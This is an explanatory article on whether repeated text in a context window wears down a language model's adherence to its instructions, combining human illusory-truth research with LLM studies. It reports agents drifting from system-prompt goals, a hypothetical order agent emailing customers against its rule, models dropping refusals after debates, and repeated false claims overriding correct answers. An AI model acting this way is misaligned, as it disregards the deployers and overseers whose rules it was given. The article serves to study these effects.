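# Does repeated exposure wear down a language model's commitment to its instructions?

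## What would it mean for a model's commitment to its instructions to wear down?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time by predicting what should come next. Companies that use these models give them written instructions, such as to discuss only cooking or never to give out a customer's address. During a long task, a model also reads a great deal of other text, some of which recurs. People tend to rate a statement they have met before as truer than a new one, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Repetition might have a comparable effect on a model, making it less likely to follow its instructions as the same material recurs. Testing for this requires some idea of what in a model could wear down.

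### The text in view

Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that one token is about four characters of English, or three quarters of a word. The context window is all the text a model can read when it produces its next output, including instructions, conversation, tool results and its own earlier replies. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* calls this a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the far larger body of text the model learns from in training. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of 1 million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words.

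A model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output, hold what it learned in training. A conversation normally doesn't change them, so an ordinary commercial model has the same weights at the two-hundredth step of a task as at the first. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) argues for a different arrangement but acknowledges that commercial assistants overwhelmingly keep their weights frozen and rely on the context for memory. Some research models are exceptions. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) compares frozen models with versions that update some of their weights as they work through a document.

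A frozen model therefore can't wear down as a person might, by getting tired or changing in some lasting way between the first request and the tenth. If it answers the same question differently at step 200, the difference must come from the text in its context window at that point or from randomness in how it picks tokens.

The context window also doesn't always hold the full conversation. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* explains that Claude summarises earlier messages when a conversation nears the limit. Engineers call this compaction, and in the tests in *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, only 36.8% of the knowledge survived three rounds of it. Before concluding that a model's commitment to an instruction has worn down, an experimenter has to check that a summary hasn't dropped the instruction.

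### Which instructions come first

The system prompt contains the instructions that the model's deployer puts at the start of the context. User messages, the model's replies and any tool output follow, each labeled with its source. The labels matter when instructions conflict. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how it wants its models to behave, ranks its own fixed rules highest, followed by system messages (which OpenAI reserves for itself), messages from the developer who builds an application, and user messages. Under this scheme, a shop's system prompt would count as a developer message. Tool output and the model's own earlier messages have no authority unless a higher instruction gives them some.

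*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) writes a similar order as a formula:

$$\text{system} \succ \text{user} \succ \text{history} \succ \text{tool}$$

It illustrates the order with a system prompt that forbids sharing project details outside an organisation and an email that arrives as a tool result. If the user has asked for a summary of the inbox, the email is only material to summarise. In another setting, the same email amounts to a directive to share the details, and the model should follow the system prompt instead.

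Under the *Model Spec*, a model should not let lower-ranking content, "including its own previous messages", affect how it interprets higher-ranking principles. Read literally, this means that repeated requests should not wear down the model's commitment to its instructions. A user's thirtieth request to break a developer's rule has the same rank as the first, and all thirty together still rank below the rule.

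Actual models fall short of this. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes the Model Spec as partly a target and acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect it. Models fall short because developers typically instil the order of priority through training, as *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) points out, and a trained model can still give a user's request more weight than the system prompt that forbids it. No separate mechanism enforces the system prompt. Its tokens share a context window with all the other text, and following it is a trained tendency that the surrounding text could in principle strengthen or weaken.

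### The agent loop

The surrounding text grows fastest when a model works as an agent, using tools in a loop and reading the results in its context. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the request and its result to the end of the prompt, and sends the extended prompt back. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools, which can take hundreds of rounds.

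Codex does not rely on the server to store the previous request, so each new prompt begins with the entire previous prompt, followed by the latest events. An action from step 5 is therefore part of the input at every step from 6 to 200, or 195 times.

A person who reread a note 195 times would become more familiar with it, because each reading leaves a trace in memory. Rereading does not change the weights of a frozen model, and the note still appears only once in the context. Much of the rereading does not even take place, because, according to Bolin, the server stores its computation for the unchanged part of the prompt and reuses it. The nearest counterpart to repeated exposure in a model is the same content appearing several times within one context window.

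The OpenAI document notes that developers may send a model "assistant" messages that it never wrote. A researcher can therefore invent an agent's history, delete part of a real one, or repeat the same line forty times while leaving everything else unchanged.

### Measuring adherence

"Commitment" is an awkward term for what is being measured, because in psychology it also refers to a principle of persuasion, that people who have taken even a small position feel some pressure to act consistently with it. This principle is a standard explanation of the foot-in-the-door technique, in which a person is asked to agree to a small request before a large one. On this account, an agent that had bent a rule once might be "committed" to bending it again, and the word would then describe both the agent's adherence to its instructions and the pressure that weakens it.

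Adherence has no such second sense. It is the probability that a model acts as instructed at a given point in the context:

$$A(c) = P(\text{action follows the instruction} \mid x, c)$$

Here *x* is a test situation and *c* is the text that has accumulated before it. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the same form to compare the action a model chooses when nothing comes before the question with the action it chooses after a debate or a long reading session.

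To illustrate the measurement, suppose a retailer's order-processing agent has a system prompt instructing it never to email customers and to pass every query to the staff. Researchers test it with a missing parcel that a quick email to the customer would clear up. They insert this test at step 5 in 100 runs and at step 200 in another 100. The agent sends the email in 2 of the runs with the early test and 11 of those with the late test, so adherence falls from 98% to 89%. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance in about one in fifty such comparisons.

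A single broken rule at step 200 would have shown very little, because the agent sometimes broke the rule at step 5 too, when its context was almost empty. The test also has to be the same at both points. If later orders involved more missing parcels, the agent would break the rule more often even if its adherence hadn't changed.

Some experiments use a graded score in place of a yes or no. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, gave agents a simulated investment fund and a goal in the system prompt, such as maximising profit, then tracked goal drift, an agent's departure over time from that goal. Their score at time *t* is

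$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

where the *B* terms are the money in stocks that suit the goal, the money in stocks that work against it, and the whole budget. An agent with everything in the right stocks scores 0, and one with everything in the wrong stocks scores 1. The score describes the portfolio as it stands at that step, so an agent that strays and then corrects itself returns to 0. A running total would have held the lapse against it for good.

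Measuring a model's commitment to its instructions requires testing it over time, not just checking once at the start whether it puts the system prompt above the user. Menon and colleagues also ran the one-time check, using a user message that directly contradicted the system prompt. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run and also resisted drift well. Qwen3-235B, which did next best on the check, drifted readily in several of the longer simulations.

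### Five possible causes

In the example, adherence fell by nine percentage points between step 5 and step 200. The two steps differ in many ways, at least five of which could explain the fall.

| Possible cause | What has accumulated by step 200 | A comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| The same content, repeated | The remark "an email would settle this" stands in 40 order records | Replace 39 of the copies with unrelated remarks of the same length |
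| More text of any kind | Thousands of lines of stock lists and delivery logs | Put the extra logs before the rule, so that length grows and distance does not |
| Greater distance from the instruction | The rule stands some 150,000 tokens before the decision | Keep the total length and move the rule close to the decision |
| New arguments or evidence | A customer has reported that the staff's phone line is dead | Replace the report with a message of equal length that has no bearing on the rule |
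| Precedent | At step 60 the agent emailed someone a receipt, and nobody objected | Rewrite step 60 so that the agent passed the matter to the staff |

Only the first row describes a repetition effect, which is the difference that another copy of the same content makes when everything else stays equal. In practice, adding copies usually changes other things too. Forty copies of a remark are longer than one, and if they come after the rule, they also push the rule further from the decision. An experimenter who compares one copy with forty therefore varies repetition, length and distance together, and needs a third condition, with forty different remarks of the same length, to separate the effect of repetition from the other two.

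Context length alone, without repeated exposure, could plausibly explain why a model stops following an instruction. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes "context rot", a decline in how accurately models recall what is in their context as the number of tokens grows. It attributes the decline partly to the models' design, which relates every token to every other. This gives *n*² relations for *n* tokens, or a million for 1,000 tokens and ten billion for 100,000. Training text also contains more short sequences than long ones, so models get less training in connecting distant passages. An agent affected by context rot could break the email rule after 200 steps of delivery logs even if no line appeared twice.

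Unlike the other causes, new evidence can make a change of conduct reasonable. If a manager with the authority to lift the rule has done so, an agent that starts emailing customers is working properly. Evidence can also look like repetition. Forty independent customer reports of a dead phone line are stronger evidence than one, but forty copies of one customer's message add nothing to the first. A test of repetition alone therefore needs copies that plainly come from a single source.

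A precedent doesn't need to be repeated to have an effect, since after one earlier email the agent may treat emailing as what it does in such cases. There is evidence that past conduct can influence a model by itself. In the investment simulation, Menon and colleagues found that several models which kept to their goal for 30 steps under pressure drifted when they had to continue from the record of a weaker agent that had already strayed. Precedents can also accumulate, and an agent with ten forbidden emails in its record has been exposed to both precedent and repetition.

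### Belief, statement and action

Adherence concerns what a model does. Accumulated text might instead change what the model states, or what it in some internal sense takes to be true, and these three can be inconsistent with one another. The order-processing agent might say, when asked, that it must never email customers, then email one at the next step. It might also argue at length that the rule is pointless but keep obeying it.

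Geng and colleagues measured changes in models' statements and actions separately. They put moral dilemmas and safety questions to models, had each model debate the matter with another for ten rounds, and then asked the same questions again. To measure actions, they had the models choose between tools, where each choice implied a position. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and its action in 40.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its stated position in 24.9% of cases and its action in 40.0%, so asking it only for its opinion would have missed much of the change. When one side did all the persuading, stated positions moved within the first few rounds, while actions kept shifting as the conversation lengthened.

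Those figures come from 2025 models, and some answers would change if the question were asked again without a debate. A debate also supplies new arguments, so the result reflects new evidence rather than repetition. Geng and colleagues leave internal belief to future work, and note that neither a model's words nor its actions need match it. An experiment in which a model rates a repeated claim as truer therefore measures what the model states, and a separate test is needed to find out whether the model would break a rule because of that claim.

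## How does repetition change what people believe and tolerate?

Psychologists have been asking people to rate repeated claims since the 1970s. In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) gave people 60 statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart, and asked how certain they were that each statement was true or false. The statements were plausible claims about politics, sports, the arts and other fields that few college students would know. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a later paper on the same effect, reproduces two of them: the true statement that in Malaysia the wife of a man jailed for drunkenness goes to jail too, and the false statement that divorce exists only in technically advanced societies.

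Some of the statements appeared in every session, and others appeared only once. Ratings of the repeated statements rose, whether the statements were true or false, while ratings of the others stayed the same. People had therefore not simply become more generous with their ratings by the third session, because ratings of the one-off statements would have risen too. They are also unlikely to have been looking up the answers, since ratings of the false statements would then have fallen.

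Later researchers measured this effect in two ways, which Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010), in *The truth about the truth*, kept apart when they pooled the results of earlier studies. One way is to compare a person's second rating of a statement with the first. The other is to compare repeated statements with new ones in the same session. Either way, the size of the effect is usually given as

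$$d = \frac{M_{\text{repeated}} - M_{\text{new}}}{SD}$$

where the *M* terms are average ratings and *SD* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings spread. (For the first comparison, the earlier rating takes the place of the rating for new statements.) Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, give the 2010 results as 0.39 for the first comparison and 0.53 for the second.

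Their own analysis covers 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies that found nothing seem to be missing from the published record, and after correcting for this they estimate an effect size of 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. If ratings follow a bell curve, this means the average repeated statement is rated higher than about 64% of new ones, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

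Repetition makes a claim modestly more believable. This holds for children and old people, for true and false claims, and for paraphrases as well as exact copies. The effect is smaller for news headlines (0.17) than for the trivia and general-knowledge statements used in most experiments (0.41). Ye and colleagues suggest this may be because people read social media more warily, and because researchers often picked headlines without checking that readers would be unsure of them.

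The effect also fades. Henderson, Simons and Barr, in *The trajectory of truth*, tested people immediately and after a day, a week and a month. Truth ratings averaged 4.52 for repeated statements and 4.14 for new ones over the four delays, and the gap narrowed as the delay grew. Ye and colleagues found no such steady decline across studies, but those studies differ in much besides delay, so a comparison within one experiment is better evidence.

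### Why repeated claims seem truer

The usual explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes in a statement. Someone who reads for the second time that a giraffe's gestation lasts 425 days gets through the sentence more quickly. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* explains that people notice this ease more readily than its source. They have also learned from ordinary life that statements that are easy to take in are more often true. The reader therefore treats the ease as a sign that the claim is right, although it comes only from having read the sentence before.

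If this is correct, anything that makes a statement easier to take in should make it seem truer, even on a first encounter. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, cite Reber and Schwarz, who found that people rated statements as truer when the print was easy to read, and Lev-Ari and Keysar, who found the same for speech that was easy to understand. According to Ye and colleagues, the effect of repetition reversed in experiments where people had come to associate ease with falsehood.

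Familiarity is another possible explanation. A person who recognises the claim about giraffes may assume that somebody else vouches for it, because they have seen it before. Familiarity can't explain the effect of clear print on claims the reader has never seen. For claims the reader has seen, the effects of familiarity and ease are hard to separate, because familiar sentences are also easier to process.

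Unkelbach and Rom proposed a third account, the referential theory, in which belief in a statement depends on how coherently its parts are linked in memory. Most people already link "student" with "teacher", but not "sailor" with "secretary". Reading the giraffe statement links "giraffe", "gestation" and "425 days", and these links make the statement seem coherent at the next reading. On this theory the meaning has to stay the same, so a second sentence that related giraffes and 425 days differently would not make the first one more believable.

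The effects of paraphrases, which preserve a statement's meaning but change its words, fit both accounts, because an idea can become easier to grasp even when the wording is new. Ye and colleagues found an average effect of 0.63 for paraphrases and 0.36 for exact repetition, but the difference was not significant, and only 16 of their 366 results involved paraphrases. Hassan and Barber treat fluency as a product of coherent links in memory, which would make the two accounts descriptions of one process.

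### Does knowing the right answer help?

Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, found that repetition raised people's truth ratings even of statements they knew enough to reject. Researchers had long assumed that repetition affects belief only in claims people are unsure about. The study used statements that contradicted common knowledge, for example that the leopard is the fastest land animal. It estimated what people knew from published norms, and also from a quiz that participants took after the experiment.

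They then asked which comes first when a person judges a statement, the feeling of ease or the search for knowledge. Let *F* be the probability that ease decides the answer, *K* the probability that the person retrieves the relevant knowledge, and *G* the probability of guessing "true" when neither helps. If ease comes first, the probability of calling a false statement true is

$$P_{\text{ease first}} = F + (1-F)(1-K)G$$

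and if knowledge comes first, it is

$$P_{\text{knowledge first}} = (1-K)\left[F + (1-F)G\right]$$

The difference is large for a statement that most people know is false. Suppose *K* is 0.9, *G* is 0.5, and repetition raises *F* from 0.2 to 0.4. If ease comes first, the share of people who call the statement true rises from 24% to 43%. If knowledge comes first, it rises only from 6% to 7%, because most people retrieve the right answer before ease can influence them.

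The ease-first formula fitted the data better, and Fazio and colleagues concluded that people sometimes neglect knowledge they have. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes this, mainly on the grounds that the knowledge-first formula was not tested fairly. The original version of that formula could not separate ease from guessing, and it assumed that people spot a falsehood as readily as they confirm a truth. With both faults corrected, the two formulas fitted seven earlier data sets about equally well.

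New experiments were needed to choose between the knowledge-first and ease-first formulas. In the first, 198 people judged true statements, plausible falsehoods and implausible falsehoods, half of which they had seen before. The effect of repetition was 0.37 for the true statements, 0.25 for the plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for the implausible ones. The knowledge-first formula fitted these answers well, while the ease-first formula fitted them badly. In the second, 126 students saw a hint before each statement that either reminded them of the relevant fact or was unrelated to it. The knowledge-first formula again fitted better, though not closely. The helpful hints made people much more accurate, but the effect of repetition stayed about the same.

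That last result suggests that reminding people of the facts may not cancel the effect. Strong knowledge seems to reduce it but not eliminate it, whichever process comes first.

### From one repetition to twenty-seven

Most experiments repeat a claim at most three times, far fewer than an agent might encounter in its context. In Hassan and Barber's first experiment, people saw 50 trivia statements one, three, five, seven or nine times each, for four seconds at a time, and rated how interesting they were. A week later, the same people rated the truth of these statements and 50 new ones on a scale from 1 to 6. The second experiment showed fewer statements, up to 27 times each.

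| Times shown in the first session | Average truth rating, first experiment | Average truth rating, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (new) | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

A single showing raised the rating by 0.62 points in the second experiment. The next 26 showings together added 0.61. Hassan and Barber describe the relation as logarithmic, meaning that after *n* showings the rating is roughly

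$$R(n) = a + b\ln(n+1)$$

with *a* the rating of a new statement and *b* a constant. In both experiments this curve matched people's ratings better than a straight line did. But the averages level off even sooner than a logarithm would. On the curve, going from 1 showing to 27 should add nearly four times as much as the first showing did, and it added about the same. Hassan and Barber found no significant gain beyond nine showings.

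Because a logarithm has no upper limit, the researchers infer that ratings could in theory keep rising indefinitely, by ever smaller amounts. The data give little support for this. They also come from small groups, 51 people in the first experiment and 57 in the second, after many who had signed up dropped out or failed attention checks. The early jump is the well-supported part of the result. If the order-processing agent with the same remark in forty records responded as people do, the first few copies would have most of the effect.

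### When more repetition backfires

For some judgements, the effect of repetition eventually reverses. People who see an unfamiliar shape or word several times tend to like it more, even without learning anything about it, which is known as the mere exposure effect. According to a meta-analysis cited by Hassan and Barber, liking increases up to about 62 exposures and then declines. In another meta-analysis, attitudes to advertisements peaked at about ten exposures. Advertising researchers call the period when repetition helps "wear-in" and the period when it no longer helps or does harm "wear-out".

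Suspicion may be part of the reason. In an experiment by Koch and Zerback, described by Hassan and Barber, people read a newspaper interview in which the founder of a microcredit scheme claimed one, three, five or seven times that microcredits had reduced poverty in emerging nations. Their statistical analysis separated two opposing effects. Repetition itself made the claim more believable, but it also made readers think the founder was trying to persuade them, so they trusted him less and rated the claim lower.

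The trivia experiments gave people no reason for that suspicion, since nobody gains when a stranger believes a claim about giraffes. Hassan and Barber accept that their curve might have turned down if they had used persuasive messages or more repetitions. A user who asks an agent thirty times to break a rule is more like the microcredit founder than a list of trivia, so we can't clearly predict from the human evidence that the thirtieth request will work better than the third.

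### Repetition and moral judgement

An instruction such as "never email customers" is not a factual claim, and an agent could still represent it accurately but come to treat a breach as less serious. The closest human evidence concerns how wrong people think something is. Effron and Raj (2020), in *Misinformation and Morality*, studied this with false news headlines about American politics. In their first experiment, 138 people saw six headlines four times each and rated them on qualities such as how funny or well written they were. They then saw these six mixed with six new ones, right after a message told them that fact-checkers had confirmed all twelve were false.

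Participants rated how unethical and how acceptable it would be to publish each headline, and the researchers combined the two ratings into a condemnation score from 0 to 100. New headlines scored 70.4 and familiar ones 66.4. Participants also said they were more likely to share familiar headlines than new ones (an average of 1.62 versus 1.49 on a scale from 1 to 7) and less likely to block an acquaintance who posted them (2.29 versus 2.47). They were not significantly less willing to post a critical comment about familiar headlines.

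Belief can't easily explain why people condemned the familiar headlines less. On a four-point scale of accuracy, people rated the familiar headlines 1.45 and the new ones 1.43, a difference well within chance. Effron and Raj speculate that a familiar falsehood can feel true even to someone who knows better, and that this feeling softens their moral judgement. Later experiments in the series found that one earlier encounter was enough, and that the effect remained after allowing for how likeable and popular people thought the headlines were. People were also more likely to actually share headlines they had seen before.

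The changes are small, and participants' condemnation of publication was still 66 out of 100. Nobody in the first experiment told participants not to share the headlines, so its results are evidence of how people regard a norm, and only indirect evidence of whether they would disobey an instruction.

In those headlines, the questionable act was publishing something false. Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023), in *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical*, studied how people judge the wrongdoing that a headline describes. Earlier laboratory studies had found that people rated a misdeed about 2.3 points less unethical, on a 100-point scale, after reading about it repeatedly within a few minutes. Pillai and colleagues asked whether the effect would also occur in everyday life, where people are distracted and a day or more can pass between readings.

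Researchers sent 607 American adults five headlines a day by text message for 15 days. Some described invented corporate misdeeds, such as a cosmetics company harming animals, and the rest were true stories used as filler. On day 16, each person rated eight of the invented misdeeds they had received and eight new ones. Counting this final survey, they had seen each of the familiar ones 2, 4, 8 or 16 times. They rated, from 0 to 100, how unethical the conduct was, how angry it made them, how unusual it seemed and how likely the story was to be true.

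People judged the familiar misdeeds less unethical than the new ones, and generally became more lenient with more repetitions. They also thought the familiar stories were truer, and most of that increase came in the first few encounters. An earlier experiment found no increase in leniency between the second and sixth readings. But if moral judgement follows a flattening curve like the one for truth, the later changes would be small, and the experiment could have missed them.

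It is odd that repetition makes a misdeed seem both more real and less wrong, because a real misdeed ought to upset people more than an invented one. Pillai and colleagues suggest that people may explain away wrongdoing that seems real so they can keep believing that the world is fair. For the leniency itself, they favour a simpler explanation, that each reading provokes less anger than the last. Vanderbilt University (2023), where Pillai and Fazio worked, reported that familiar headlines made people less angry, and that the less angry people were, the more mildly they judged the misdeed. The link between anger and judgement is a correlation, so it doesn't establish that the loss of anger caused the leniency. Earlier studies gave mixed support to another explanation, that repeated misdeeds come to seem normal.

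### Designing a comparable experiment for a model

Researchers can use much of the same method to run such an experiment on a language model. The baseline should be new items, as it has been since 1977, and these should come after as much other text as the repeated items do. Researchers can also have a model judge the same statement with nine copies of it in the context and with none, which isn't possible with people because they can't forget a statement at will.

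Experiments on repetition should rotate which items are repeated. Otherwise, a researcher who happened to repeat the more plausible statements would find an effect of repetition where there was none. Hassan and Barber prepared ten versions of their first experiment so that, across participants, each group of statements was new as often as it was repeated, and was used at every number of showings. Pillai and colleagues rotated their headlines through 16 schedules.

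Testing several numbers of copies is better than testing only two, because a comparison of zero with 27 would not show whether the effect levelled off after the third copy or rose and then fell, as liking does. Experiments also need to account for the position of the copies. Hassan and Barber showed theirs in random order and did not record the order. Pillai and colleagues sent some headlines at intervals and others on consecutive days at the end, but could not analyse the difference because the headlines sent on consecutive days were also the most recent. The same problem would arise in a context window if the last of 27 copies were next to the question and a single copy were 50,000 tokens earlier.

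The task during exposure also affects the result. Hassan and Barber first asked how interesting each statement was, and asked whether it was true only later. In the studies that Ye and colleagues pooled, repetition had an effect of only 0.10 on people who had judged truth at the first exposure, compared with 0.42 on people who had done an unrelated task. With a model, there is another reason to ask about truth only later. Its first answer would stay in the context, so a later answer that matched it might result from that first answer rather than from the repeated claim.

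Finally, the experiment should measure more than judgments of truth. Effron and Raj's first experiment would have found no effect of repetition if it had measured only perceived accuracy. After the order-processing agent reads that an email would settle the matter, the experiment could separately test whether it rates the remark as true, whether it thinks emailing the customer would be acceptable, and whether it sends the email.

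## Does repeating a claim change what a language model says is true?

An early experiment on the illusory truth effect in a language model gave people and the model the same statements in the same order. In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) wrote 100 statements, such as the claim that orchids grow wild on every continent, and recruited 1,000 British adults to rate them. They also ran text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI has since withdrawn, 1,000 times as a simulated participant. Each participant rated 32 statements from 1 to 6 on truth, interest, importance or sentiment (how sad or cheerful the statement was), then rated a second set of 32, half of which were repeated from the first.

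The model kept nothing from one prompt to the next, so the second prompt began with a list of the earlier statements and the ratings the model had given them. If the model had first rated a statement on a quality other than truth, it later gave that statement a higher truth rating than it gave a new one. The rise was 0.54 points for a statement in the middle of the scale, compared with 0.26 among people. Ratings of interest, importance and sentiment did not rise significantly for the model or for people. This pattern fits the illusory truth effect better than the mere exposure effect, which should have raised the other ratings too.

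Repetition had no effect when people rated truth both times, and none when the model did, though the model may have copied its earlier rating from the prompt. The model's truth ratings were also erratic. It gave the statement that spiders have exactly six legs an average of 6.0, or "definitely true", while people gave it 2.0.

### Four models, four patterns

In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) reused the 100 statements with newer models. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and three small models with publicly available weights, Google's Gemma-3-4b, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each model played a Twitter/X user and received five news feeds of four tweets each. One statement appeared in all five feeds, and 15 filler statements appeared once each. The model could reshare, comment on or ignore each tweet. Then, in the same context window, it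 rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 on truth, importance, interest or sentiment.

The researchers did this for every statement with ten sets of filler, and ran each version three times. They also tried the three open models at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. This gave 336,000 ratings. The model rated repeated and new statements after the same feeds, so the amount of text it had read can't explain a difference in their ratings.

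They described the results with an equation adapted from the 2023 study. If *r* is a statement's average rating when it is new and *r′* its average rating after repetition, then

$$r' = r + \text{offset} + (r-4)\times\text{tilt}$$

The offset is the change for a statement that starts at 4, the middle of the scale. The tilt describes how the change depends on the starting point. For Gemma's truth ratings at the higher temperature, the offset was 0.868 and the tilt −0.365. Suppose Gemma rates "Dogs never live more than 10 years" at 2, "probably false", when the statement is new. After five showings, the equation predicts

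$$r' = 2 + 0.868 + (2-4)\times(-0.365) \approx 3.6$$

which is close to "uncertain". A statement that starts at 6 would rise only to about 6.1. Repetition therefore did most for the statements that Gemma would otherwise have rated false. A ceiling on the scale doesn't seem to be the reason, because the estimates hardly changed when the researchers left out statements that started above 6.

A second analysis compared the models and the four qualities directly. This table gives the average rating of repeated statements minus the average rating of new ones.

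| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma shows a genuine illusory truth effect, because its truth ratings rose more than its other ratings. The evidence is less clear than for GPT-3, since Gemma also rated repeated statements as more important and more cheerful. Qwen's importance ratings rose more than its truth ratings, which looks like a mere exposure effect. Llama rated repeated statements very slightly truer but lower on everything else. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change, but it rated repeated statements as less interesting.

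Gemma's and Qwen's truth ratings rose by about a sixth of the scale's range. Hassan and Barber found a similar rise in people, about a seventh of the range after five showings. But the people rated the statements a week later, while the models rated them immediately.

The experiment compared five showings with none, so it can't rule out that a single showing would have had the same effect. The models also reacted to the repeated tweet each time they saw it. In a run that the researchers print in full, the tweet claimed that some women see extra colours. The model ignored it in the first two feeds, reshared it in the next three, and then rated the claim "possibly true". By then its context contained its three reshares as well as the five copies of the claim, so part of the effect may come from the model following its own earlier behaviour.

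The ratings also depended heavily on the surrounding text. Differences between sets of filler tweets accounted for 25.3% of the variation in ratings, and differences between statements for 24.3%. Repetition, the choice of model and the quality being rated together explained 6.4%. The average effects of repetition are still precise, but they would be a poor guide to how a model will rate a particular claim in a particular context. The 336,000 ratings were not all independent, because the three runs of each version were practically identical even at the high temperature.

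### Putting the wrong answer in the prompt

In *Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation*, Fastowski and Kasneci (2024) tested for a larger effect than a slightly higher truth rating, by checking whether repetition could make a model give a wrong answer to a question it had previously answered correctly. They put a false claim in the prompt, such as that Alfred Hitchcock directed *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and then asked who directed the film. The claim appeared once, twice, five times or ten times. The table shows how often each model still gave the right answer.

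| Copies of the false sentence | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Mistral-7B | LLaMA-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 98.2% | 100% | 82.9% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 78.1% | 51.6% | 35.9% |
| 2 | 75.9% | 64.2% | 35.2% | 23.1% |
| 5 | 71.0% | 59.2% | 28.7% | 18.2% |
| 10 | 68.7% | 57.8% | 26.5% | 15.8% |

Here repetition clearly has an effect beyond the first copy, but the effect levels off quickly, as it does in people. GPT-4o's score fell 16 percentage points with the second copy and another seven over the next eight. The models also became more confident in their wrong answers as the number of copies grew, judging by the probabilities they assigned to the words in those answers.

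A single unrelated sentence lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by only about three points, so the content of the false sentence mattered. The experiment didn't test ten unrelated sentences, but a few extra lines seem unlikely to lower accuracy this much through length alone. Bouleimen and colleagues cite GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 as resilient to repeated falsehoods in this experiment and compare them with GPT-5-nano. Both were more resilient than the two smaller models, but GPT-4o still lost 30 points, which suggests that repetition did affect it.

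The questions in that experiment had answers that the models already knew. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, used invented people, places and organisations, so that models had no stored knowledge to fall back on. They gave 13 open-weight models two conflicting accounts of the same detail, for example a person's profession, and attributed each account to an invented source. To measure the influence of the sources, they compared the probability of an answer with and without the attributions:

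$$SP = P(A \mid \text{sources named}) - P(A \mid \text{no sources named})$$

A positive value means that naming the sources made the model favour answer *A*. Most models favoured claims from governments and newspapers over claims from private individuals and social media users. Repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse that preference, although a model that weighed evidence well would have ignored the second copy. Earlier researchers had found that models tend to side with the majority, and Schuster and colleagues separated the effect of repetition from that of a true majority of sources.

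None of this shows that the models believed the repeated claims. A model might treat the second copy of a false sentence as a sign that the prompt's author wants that answer. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a model to believe whatever its prompt asserts, and tested an unmodified small model, Qwen3-8B, for comparison. When Qwen3-8B used a false claim from its system prompt, it almost always said where the claim came from. Only 9% of its answers to simple questions used the claim without naming the source.

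They also examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output, with a tool that translates them into related words. When the unmodified model processed text that relied on a false fact from the prompt, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared more often than when the prompt contained no fact. So something in a model's computation can still mark a claim as false even when the claim is in its prompt. But a retrained version of the model had written the text, so the test doesn't establish that the mark remains when the unmodified model itself goes along with a claim. The test also used only one copy of each fact. Whether ten copies would remove the mark is unknown, and the answer is important for interpreting the drop in GPT-4o's accuracy.

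### Long debates and long books

An ordinary conversation contains much more than one sentence. Geng and colleagues compared models' answers before and after a debate, and did the same for one-sided persuasion, reading and online research. In the persuasion task, a second model argued for ten rounds, using one of five techniques, such as supplying facts or encouraging empathy.

GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases after a debate. When the persuader relied on facts, it changed its stated position in 72.7% of cases and its choice of action in 43.3%. Under the same technique, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its stated position in 27.2% of cases and its action in 37.8%. Grok 4, made by xAI, took part only in the reading and research tasks. After reading political books and documents of up to 80,000 words, it changed its stated position on 27.2% of political questions and its action on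 23.3%.

Some of GPT-5's changes of position were probably towards more caution. Half the questions in the debates and persuasion tasks were safety queries, chosen because one model would answer them and the other refused. Claude Sonnet 4 often refused and argued that the query was harmful, and Geng and colleagues think this helped it persuade its opponent. The headline figures combine changes towards caution with changes in the other direction, so a change of position in them isn't necessarily a lapse.

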